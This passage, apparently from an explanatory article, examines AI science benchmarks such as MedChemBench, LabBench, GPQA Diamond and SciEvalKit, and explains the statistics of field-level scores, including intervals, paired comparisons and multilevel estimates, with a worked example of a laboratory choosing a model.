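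IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two of the problems. In one, the model has to attach two side groups to a given core while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. GPT-6 Astra was right in all ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all ten, building a ring of only 15 atoms. GPT-5.6 Luna also failed all ten, splitting the molecule into two unconnected pieces.

The other problem concerns three compounds that block PRMT5, a protein of interest in cancer research. The model must predict how strongly each compound blocks the protein inside cells, how easily it crosses a cell barrier, and how quickly liver enzymes break it down. In the experimental results that OpenAI withheld, compound 23 worked at a lower concentration, but compound 24 crossed the barrier more easily and lasted longer. A chemist can derive the correct structure of a compound by following rules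 but has to estimate these properties from related compounds, so even an excellent chemist would probably lose some of the credit.

The second benchmark, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), from Gamow Labs, uses 20 decisions from the records of laboratories working on drug discovery and genomics. An agent receives the records that existed at the time and must commit to a next step. Its response is scored against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, but Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus took 35.

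The five agents tested met 47% of the criteria that required them to identify what something is, and 21% of those that required them to choose, commit or rank. None met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The largest group of criteria, 70 of the 406, concerned experiment design, and the best agent met 9% of those 70.

The agents mostly failed on the same criteria. All five missed 182 of them, and all five met 31. If they had failed independently at their overall rates, all five would have missed about 59 and all five would have met about one. So some criteria are hard for every current model, and choosing a different model would help little with those. Unreasonable criteria would produce the same pattern, though, because nobody can guess a requirement that the task does not imply.

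Reilly and colleagues tested for this by taking five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and adding one sentence to each task that pointed to evidence Astra already had. Astra then got all five right. In one task, the records showed that a compound set off an unusually strong early inflammatory signal in dying cells, but nobody had tested whether the signal caused the cells to die. Four of the five agents designed the right test but ranked it second. The added sentence was a hint to put first the experiment that could show whether the signal caused the deaths or only accompanied them, and Astra's score rose from 20% to 75%.

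This is good evidence that the tasks are solvable and that the models have the necessary biological knowledge. It is weaker evidence that they only need their attention redirected, because recognizing that a question is about telling a cause from a bystander is a large part of what an experienced biologist contributes. Even with a hint, Astra's score on a task about preparing DNA for sequencing rose only from 35% to 40%, although it switched to the laboratory's choice.

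In LabBench, a laboratory's decision is not always the best one, so an agent could lose points for a sensible alternative. Each agent ran only once per task, and each hinted task also had a single run. Gamow Labs sells data of this kind to AI developers, so it benefits from showing that models are weak in this area.

### How much of the gap comes from graders and tools

Some of these gaps mostly reflect how testers score each kind of task. The pass mark is the clearest example. *LifeSciBench* and the FrontierScience research set both require 70% of the points to pass a task. On *LifeSciBench*, GPT-5.5 passed 25.7% of the tasks but earned 51.9% of the points. If GPT-5.2's points on the FrontierScience research items were spread the same way, its 25% success rate would correspond to about half of the points, and the gap to its 77% on the olympiad items would shrink from 52 to about 25 percentage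 points.

That still would not be a fair comparison, because olympiad answers earn no partial credit, and points for good working would presumably raise the 77% too. But it does show that success rates on rubric items and on short answers measure different things.

A response can also lose points for doing what the task asked. In an example task that Liu and colleagues published, the model gets measurements of gene activity across a slice of a cervical tumor. It must sort the measured spots into four clusters and recommend the "1–2 most promising targeted therapies", with supporting figures for the targets it recommends. The rubric gives 30 points for the clusters and most of the rest for five possible drug targets. The published rubric shows 76 points and leaves out the criteria for figures on four of the targets. If the figures for each of those targets are worth 6 points, as they are for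 the first, the total is 100.

On that assumption, a response that gets everything right and recommends the two therapies the rubric favors earns 73 points and passes. An equally accurate response that recommends only one of them, as the prompt allows, earns 53 and fails. It could recover some of the points only by discussing targets it did not recommend. This is one example out of 750, and reviewers checked that rubrics required only what the question requested, but such extra requirements are easy to miss in long rubrics.

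OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect for exact answers. A small difference in calculation or format can cause a numeric answer to be marked wrong, while an explanation with a small flaw keeps most of its points. Stricter grading therefore explains part of the gap between 14.8% on numeric tasks and 71.1% on scientific communication. OpenAI also argues, reasonably, that the strictness reflects real use, since a DNA template with one wrong letter may be useless in an experiment.

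Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* describes two other benchmarks that also give models a dataset to analyze but grade them differently. BLADE checks whether the model takes similar steps to a human scientist, and BixBench checks whether its conclusions agree with the scientists' conclusions. A model that uses a valid but unusual method would lose credit on BLADE, and one that reaches the right conclusion by a faulty method could gain credit on BixBench. Scores on the two could therefore differ widely because of the grading rather than the analysis.

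The tools available to models also differ. Wang and colleagues ran FrontierScience without web access, while Liu and colleagues allowed unrestricted browsing. Liu and colleagues also supplied files through whichever interface they used for each model, so a low score on tasks with files might partly reflect an interface that opens some formats badly. In LabBench, each agent ran in its own vendor's software.

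Differences in graders and tools cannot explain every gap. In LabBench, the agents met more than twice as many criteria for identifying things as for choosing, although all the criteria are yes-or-no judgments within the same rubrics and the agents read the same records with the same tools. The five hints changed the answers even though the grader and tools stayed the same. In the MedChemBench ring problem, any grader would mark a wrong molecule as wrong, yet one model got it right ten times and two others never did.

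The number of steps is another explanation, one that involves neither graders nor a special weakness. *LifeSciBench* tasks need four steps on average. A model that gets each step right 77% of the time, and fails the task if any step fails, would complete a four-step task about 35% of the time. With the same skills, it would look competent on short questions and poor on workflows. Rubrics reduce this effect because a response can miss a step and still reach 70% of the points. Liu and colleagues found 109 tasks that GPT-Rosalind passed less than 20% of the time while earning at least half of the points, often because it missed a required constraint or left a calculation incomplete.

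### Whether question scores predict research results

Some models with low scores have done useful research. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 proposed changes that made a molecular cloning protocol (a method for copying pieces of DNA) 79 times as efficient. GPT-5 passed a quarter of the FrontierScience research items. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working with a system from Molecule.one, found an additive that improved the yield of the Chan-Lam coupling for over 80% of the starting materials tested. OpenAI published that result on the same day as *LifeSciBench*, where GPT-5.4 passed 20.7% of tasks and came fourth of five.

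A model with a low score can still contribute to a useful discovery because a laboratory can test many of its proposals and keep the best. A model whose suggestions work 5% of the time would score 5% on a benchmark, but the probability that at least one of 40 suggestions works is about 87%. The score matters more when testing is slow, as with a cell experiment that takes weeks, than when a robot can run a reaction in an afternoon. Reilly and colleagues make the point about slow experiments in defense of LabBench.

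However, these successes are weak evidence for which model to choose. OpenAI picked them for publication, and there is no count of the projects where the same models suggested nothing useful. Nobody ran a second model on the same problem to see whether the one with the higher benchmark score did better.

The SDE benchmark scores models on questions from 43 research scenarios in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, and separately on whole research projects, where a model must propose hypotheses, design simulations or experiments and interpret the results. Models did well on some projects despite scoring poorly on the scenarios that made up those projects, and no single model was best on every project. This counts against using question scores to pick a model for a particular project, at least among models of similar strength.

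A good score on component tasks can overstate how well a model handles a complete workflow, just as a poor score can understate it. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 did well on the component tasks of AstaBench, the institute's research suite, but still struggled with the hardest complete workflows.

Scores also improve at different rates on different tasks. In the year after the first AstaBench results, the top scores rose a lot in coding and end-to-end discovery, but only moderately in data analysis and literature understanding. The end-to-end tasks may depend heavily on code, which would explain why their scores rose along with the coding scores. If so, a coding benchmark would predict the end-to-end score better than a test of scientific knowledge would.

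Over longer periods, question scores probably do reflect research ability to some extent. GPT-6.2 Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on MedChemBench, and it would be surprising if it were no better at helping medicinal chemists. But the evidence is indirect, and OpenAI says the MedChemBench results do not establish whether a model can find new drugs or improve laboratory decisions. OpenAI also cannot rule out that models saw some of the source papers during training, which would raise their benchmark scores without making them more useful on a new project.

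Liu and colleagues suggest comparing benchmark scores with studies of models used in live research programs. For the comparison to be informative, researchers would have to use several models with different scores on the same projects and count the failures. If the models' research performance tracked their scores on some task types but not others, developers could weight each part of a suite by how well it predicts research performance. None of the averaging rules now in use attempts this.

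## How precise a field score is, and how to report results by field

A chemist would rather see a model's chemistry score than its total, but the chemistry score is based on fewer questions, so chance affects it more. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 86 physics questions, 93 chemistry questions and only 19 biology questions in GPQA Diamond. The leader on the Vals AI list missed nine questions in total, so its biology score could be anywhere from 53% (if all nine were in biology) to 100% (if none were).

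### The margin of error for a small field

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* items correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The standard error (SE) is roughly how far the score typically falls from what the model would get on a very large set of similar items. The textbook 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × SE, where *p* is the score. A model that gets 17 of the 19 biology questions right scores 89.5%, with a standard error of 7.0 points and an interval from 76% to 103%, although no score can exceed 100%. If the model gets all 19 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though 19 questions are too few to establish its accuracy exactly.

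Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 benchmark results with between 3 and 100 items. Even at 100 items, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

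The Wilson interval runs from 69% to 97% for 17 of 19, and from 83% to 100% for 19 of 19. For 17 of 19, the Bayesian interval that starts by assuming every accuracy is equally likely is almost the same, at 68% to 97%.

An invented model that scores about 89% in every field of GPQA Diamond would have these results:

| Field | Items | Correct | Score | 95% Wilson interval | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
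| Physics | 86 | 77 | 89.5% | 81–94% | 43% |
| Chemistry | 93 | 83 | 89.2% | 81–94% | 47% |
| Biology | 19 | 17 | 89.5% | 69–97% | 10% |
| All | 198 | 177 | 89.4% | 84–93% | 100% |

Experts scored 81.3% on the Diamond questions. The invented model's total is clearly higher, but its biology interval extends well below 81.3%.

A model that solves five of the 20 problems in one field of FrontierScience's research set scores 25%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 11% to 47%. That score is consistent with a model that rarely solves such problems and with one that solves nearly half of them.

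Comparing two fields is even harder because both scores are uncertain. For the invented model, the standard error of the difference between physics and biology is about 8 points, so a gap would need to be about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that reasoning models gained much more from working step by step in physics than in chemistry or biology. The comparison with chemistry is fairly well supported, but the comparison with biology is based on only 19 biology questions.

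### What repeated runs can fix

A model may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so developers often run a benchmark several times and average the results. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, for example, ran the FrontierScience research problems 30 times. Averaging reduces the noise from variation between runs, but not the noise from having few questions. If the 20 physics problems happen to suit a model, they raise its score on all 30 runs.

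Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two sources:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between answers / *K*) / *n*,

where *K* is the number of answers per question. Only the second term shrinks as *K* grows. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, four answers per question halve the total variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

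*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), a study from Meta, fits a distribution to real results. In that distribution, each source of noise makes up half of a single model's variance. For a model that scores 25% on 20 problems, this implies a standard error of 9.7 points with one run and 7.0 points with 30. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.8 points, so getting much more precision than OpenAI's 30 runs provide would require more problems.

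Epoch AI measured GPT-5 at 84.5% on GPQA Diamond, with a standard error of 2.2 points. A single pass through the 198 questions would have given a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the error is spread evenly over the questions, the standard error for biology alone would be about 7 points.

A model's *temperature* controls how much its answers vary. Setting it to zero makes every run give nearly the same answer, but this doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a temperature of zero removes the noise in the answers but triples the variance between questions, because a question the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

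Whether noise from the choice of questions matters depends on what the score is for. *New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A chemist cares about generalized accuracy because she will ask the model questions other than those 93.

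Grouped items also make a field look larger than it is. *CURIE* has three tasks for each of its 74 density functional theory papers, or 222 items. If a model fails all three tasks on any paper it misreads and passes all three on the rest, the 222 items give no more information than 74 would, and the true standard error is 1.7 times what the formula gives. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

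### Comparing two models on the same items

In *SciEvalKit*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 16.92% on SciCode and GPT-5 scored 13.85%, or 11 and 9 of the 65 problems. The Wilson intervals, 10–28% and 7–24%, overlap, so the difference is not a clear lead.

Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, because both models attempted the same problems. A *paired comparison* counts only the problems that one model solved and the other did not. If all nine problems GPT-5 solved were among Gemini 3 Pro's 11, the models differ on two problems, both won by Gemini 3 Pro. One of two equally good models would win both half the time. If the models had no solved problems in common, the split would be 11 to 9, which is even weaker evidence. The lead is therefore well within chance, whichever problems each model solved.

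If each model answers each item once, a model needs a net lead of at least six items to pass this test at the usual 5% level, and six is enough only if the other model got no item right that the first got wrong. Six items are 9 percentage points on SciCode, 30 in a field with 20 items, and 32 in GPQA Diamond's biology section.

Pairing helps because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Meta's Wang estimates that a gap must be at least about 11 points to be significant without pairing and 8 points with it. Combining pairing with averaging over many answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. Pairing doesn't help when comparing one model's physics and chemistry scores, because the questions are different.

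The number of items needed to detect a gap follows from Miller's formula:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*ω*² + *σ*²(A)/*K* + *σ*²(B)/*K*) / *δ*².

Here *δ* is the gap, *ω*² measures how much the difference between models A and B varies from question to question, and each *σ*² measures how much one model's answers to the same question vary. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Miller's illustrative values are *ω*² = 1/9 and *σ*² = 1/6. Wang's rule of thumb, based on real comparisons with one answer per item, replaces the whole bracket with *p*(1 − *p*).

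| Assumptions | Items needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|
| Miller's values, one answer per item | about 1,400 |
| Miller's values, ten answers per item | about 450 |
| Miller's values, unlimited answers | about 350 |
| Wang's rule, models scoring about 50% | about 800 |
| Wang's rule, models scoring about 90% | about 280 |

The estimates vary a good deal, but all are far larger than the number of questions in any one field of GPQA Diamond or FrontierScience. With Miller's values and ten answers per question, the smallest gap that GPQA Diamond can reliably detect is about 8 points on all 198 questions, 11 points in chemistry and 24 points in biology.

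### False findings among many models and fields

Splitting the results by field also multiplies the number of comparisons. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, so six fields give 918 comparisons. If no model were better than any other in any field, a 5% test would still flag about 46 differences.

The top score in a field is also misleading, because it reflects luck as well as ability. Suppose 18 models each have a 25% chance of solving each of 20 problems. The highest score will average about 43%, and a different model will probably lead in the next field. A table of these results would look like strong evidence that the models specialize, even though they are all equally able.

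A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 918 comparisons and 20 items per field, a model would have to beat its rival by at least 16 problems out of 20. Almost no real difference is that large, so a suite with small fields can't support an open-ended search for specialists. A chemist who decides in advance to compare three models in chemistry alone makes only three comparisons, which lowers the minimum lead to seven problems. That is still a large lead, but a strong model might achieve it. *Science Prediction Universe* used another good check, which is to shuffle the field labels.

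### What a useful report contains

Readers need a field profile, which lists each field's score with its number of items and an interval, as in the table for the invented model above. The profile should also state how many answers the testers collected per item and whether the interval accounts for the choice of questions, because an interval from repeated runs alone will be too narrow for most purposes. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an early-2026 request for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

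The profile should give each field's effective weight, which often depends on the number of items rather than a deliberate choice. In GPQA Diamond, biology has 19 questions and 10% of the weight. If the three fields counted equally, the invented model's total would barely change, but its standard error would rise from 2.2 to 2.8 points because those 19 questions would count for a third of the total. Anyone who reweights a total should recompute its interval.

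Reports should give the lowest field score alongside the mean, since a high mean can hide a field where a model is unreliable. But the lowest score tends to underestimate accuracy in the model's weakest field. If a model has a 25% chance of solving each problem in six fields of 20 problems, its lowest field score will average about 13% and its highest about 38%. Reports should therefore include the lowest score's interval and compare the score with other models' lowest scores.

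The most useful thing a developer can publish is the result for every model on every item. *evalci* (2026), a free package for analyzing evaluations, takes a table of items instead of two scores, because paired tests and corrections for grouped questions need one. Meta's Wang asks leaderboards to release such results, ideally with several answers per question. Developers who want to keep the questions secret could publish only item numbers and marks.

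Stanford AIMS Lab's *ChemX* page displays results from a test of extracting chemical data as a grid of three models by 143 items. The models average 0.194, 0.188 and 0.152, and the grid shows whether the first model's small lead comes from many items or a few. The page identifies the models only by codes, so a chemist could not use it to pick one.

Item-level results also let readers choose their own weights for each field. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates its total as Σ *W*(*i*) × *p*(*i*), where *p*(*i*) is the model's reliability in field *i* and *W*(*i*) is that field's share of the intended use. A hospital and a geology department would calculate different totals from the same results.

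### Borrowing strength from other fields

When a field has few items, a *multilevel model* can improve its estimate by using the results in other fields. It treats each field's accuracy as a draw from a common distribution and pulls small fields toward the common mean. In the simplest version,

estimate = (*ν* × *μ* + number correct) / (*ν* + *n*),

where *μ* is the mean of the common distribution and *ν* says how similar the fields are, expressed as a number of imaginary items. Suppose a model gets 10 of 19 biology questions right, or 53%, and *μ* is 90%. If *ν* is 20, the biology estimate is 72%. If *ν* is 100, it is 84%. A field with 93 items would move much less.

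This improves the estimates on average if there is no reason before the test to expect one field to differ from the others. If a model's biology score is low because a safety filter blocks many biology questions, pulling it toward the mean hides the weakness the reader is looking for. *ν* is also hard to estimate, because it depends on how much fields differ, and three fields give very little evidence of that. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) does not estimate a common distribution from the four broad domains of MMLU, the general academic test. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* also keeps the main fields separate and shares information only among the subfields within each. This is a sensible compromise, because a model's organic chemistry score probably predicts its inorganic chemistry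 score better than its astronomy score does.

Xie and colleagues share information across all fields and estimate from the data how strongly to do so. In simulations of 100 models on 18 fields with 50 to 100 items each, their method estimated abilities within fields much better than treating each field separately, at every level of difference between fields they tried. Treating all fields as one ability did as well as their method when the fields were very similar and clearly worse when they were not. The simulation follows the structure their method assumes, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. The method also needs many models tested on the same items, which a laboratory comparing three models won't have.

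*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the work behind the NIST announcement, applied a related statistical model to 22 language models. On GPQA Diamond, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages did but required stronger assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data. It also estimated how hard each question was for the language models and found chemistry questions the hardest. The question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of these estimates. The chemistry result may reflect only the particular 93 questions in the set.

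### Choosing a model for a materials science laboratory

Suppose a materials science laboratory wants to choose one model and has only the *SciEvalKit* results. The models in those results are old, so this example illustrates only the method.

The laboratory begins by estimating how it will use the model, before looking at any scores. It expects half of the use to be questions about materials, 30% to be writing scientific code and 20% to be chemistry questions. The closest benchmarks are MaScQA, SciCode and ChemBench. The laboratory's score is the average with those weights:

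| Model | MaScQA (50%) | SciCode (30%) | ChemBench (20%) | Laboratory's score | Published overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.23 | 16.92 | 73.08 | 65.3 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 93.54 | 13.85 | 70.42 | 65.0 | 3 |
| o3 | 93.85 | 7.69 | 69.81 | 63.2 | 6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 83.23 | 10.77 | 69.02 | 58.7 | 12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 69.54 | 12.31 | 64.72 | 51.4 | 2 |

Qwen3-Max falls from second place to ninth of the 18 models, because its high overall rank came mostly from astronomy code. Claude 4.1 Opus rises from twelfth to fourth.

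Next, the laboratory checks which gaps are larger than chance would likely produce. By Wang's rule, the standard error of the difference between two leading models is about 1.1 points on MaScQA and 4.7 points on SciCode. After weighting, the two combine to about 1.5 points, and ChemBench adds a little more. Gemini 3 Pro's 0.3-point lead over GPT-5 is negligible, and o3 is close enough to remain a candidate. Claude 4.1 Opus is nearly 7 points behind, so the laboratory rules it out.

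The lead also depends on the weights. If the laboratory expected 60% materials questions and 20% code, GPT-5 would be ahead by 0.2 points. SciCode has faulty tests, so its scores deserve little trust. Without SciCode, the three models are within one point of each other.

Item-level results might show whether GPT-5 is better than Gemini 3 Pro on materials questions. GPT-5 missed 42 of what appear to be 650 MaScQA questions, and Gemini 3 Pro missed 57. If Gemini 3 Pro's misses include all 42 of GPT-5's, GPT-5 is almost certainly better on such questions. If the two models missed no questions in common, a difference this large would occur by chance more than one time in ten. The difference is statistically significant only if they share about 25 or more misses, and the published tables don't include the number shared.

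One MaScQA item asks how to deposit a thin metal film on silicon dioxide without the metal gathering into islands. Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to choose the right answer, an adhesion layer that bonds well to the film. A laboratory that makes thin films would find this result relevant, but one question is weak evidence for choosing a model. Even a whole MaScQA topic has only about 46 questions on average, so a score of 90% on a topic of that size has a standard error of about 4 points.

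The laboratory has used the benchmarks to narrow 18 models to three and now has to choose among them. It collects 40 problems with known answers from its own past projects, settles the marking scheme, and asks each model every problem ten times. By Miller's formula with his illustrative values, this test would detect a gap of about 17 points four times out of five. Suppose two models finish 4 points apart and the third is 20 points behind them. The laboratory drops the third and chooses between the other two by price, speed and how each company handles confidential data, since it has no good evidence that one gives better answers.

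The exercise might take a few days, mostly to write and mark the 40 problems. That seems well worth it for a laboratory that will use the model every day.

### Why a total score is still useful

Total scores are still useful alongside field profiles because they use every item and so are usually more precise. On GPQA Diamond, the invented model's standard error is 2.2 points overall and 7.0 points in biology. A developer who wants to know whether a new version is better at science in general can often detect an improvement in the total that is too small to detect in any one field.

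A total score also requires fewer items than separate field scores. With ten answers per item, detecting a 5-point gap in the total takes about 450 items by Miller's illustrative values, or 4,500 responses per model. Detecting the same gap in each of six fields takes about 2,700 items and 27,000 responses. Few developers could build and run a suite that large if it consisted of research tasks that take experts hours to write and models hours to attempt.

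Finally, a total leaves less room for picking favorable results afterward. If two equally good models take a six-field suite and ties are rare, each has about a 98% chance of leading in at least one field. Its developer could then announce that the model is the best in that science. A developer can't do this with a total whose weights were public before the test, although it can still choose which suite to quote.
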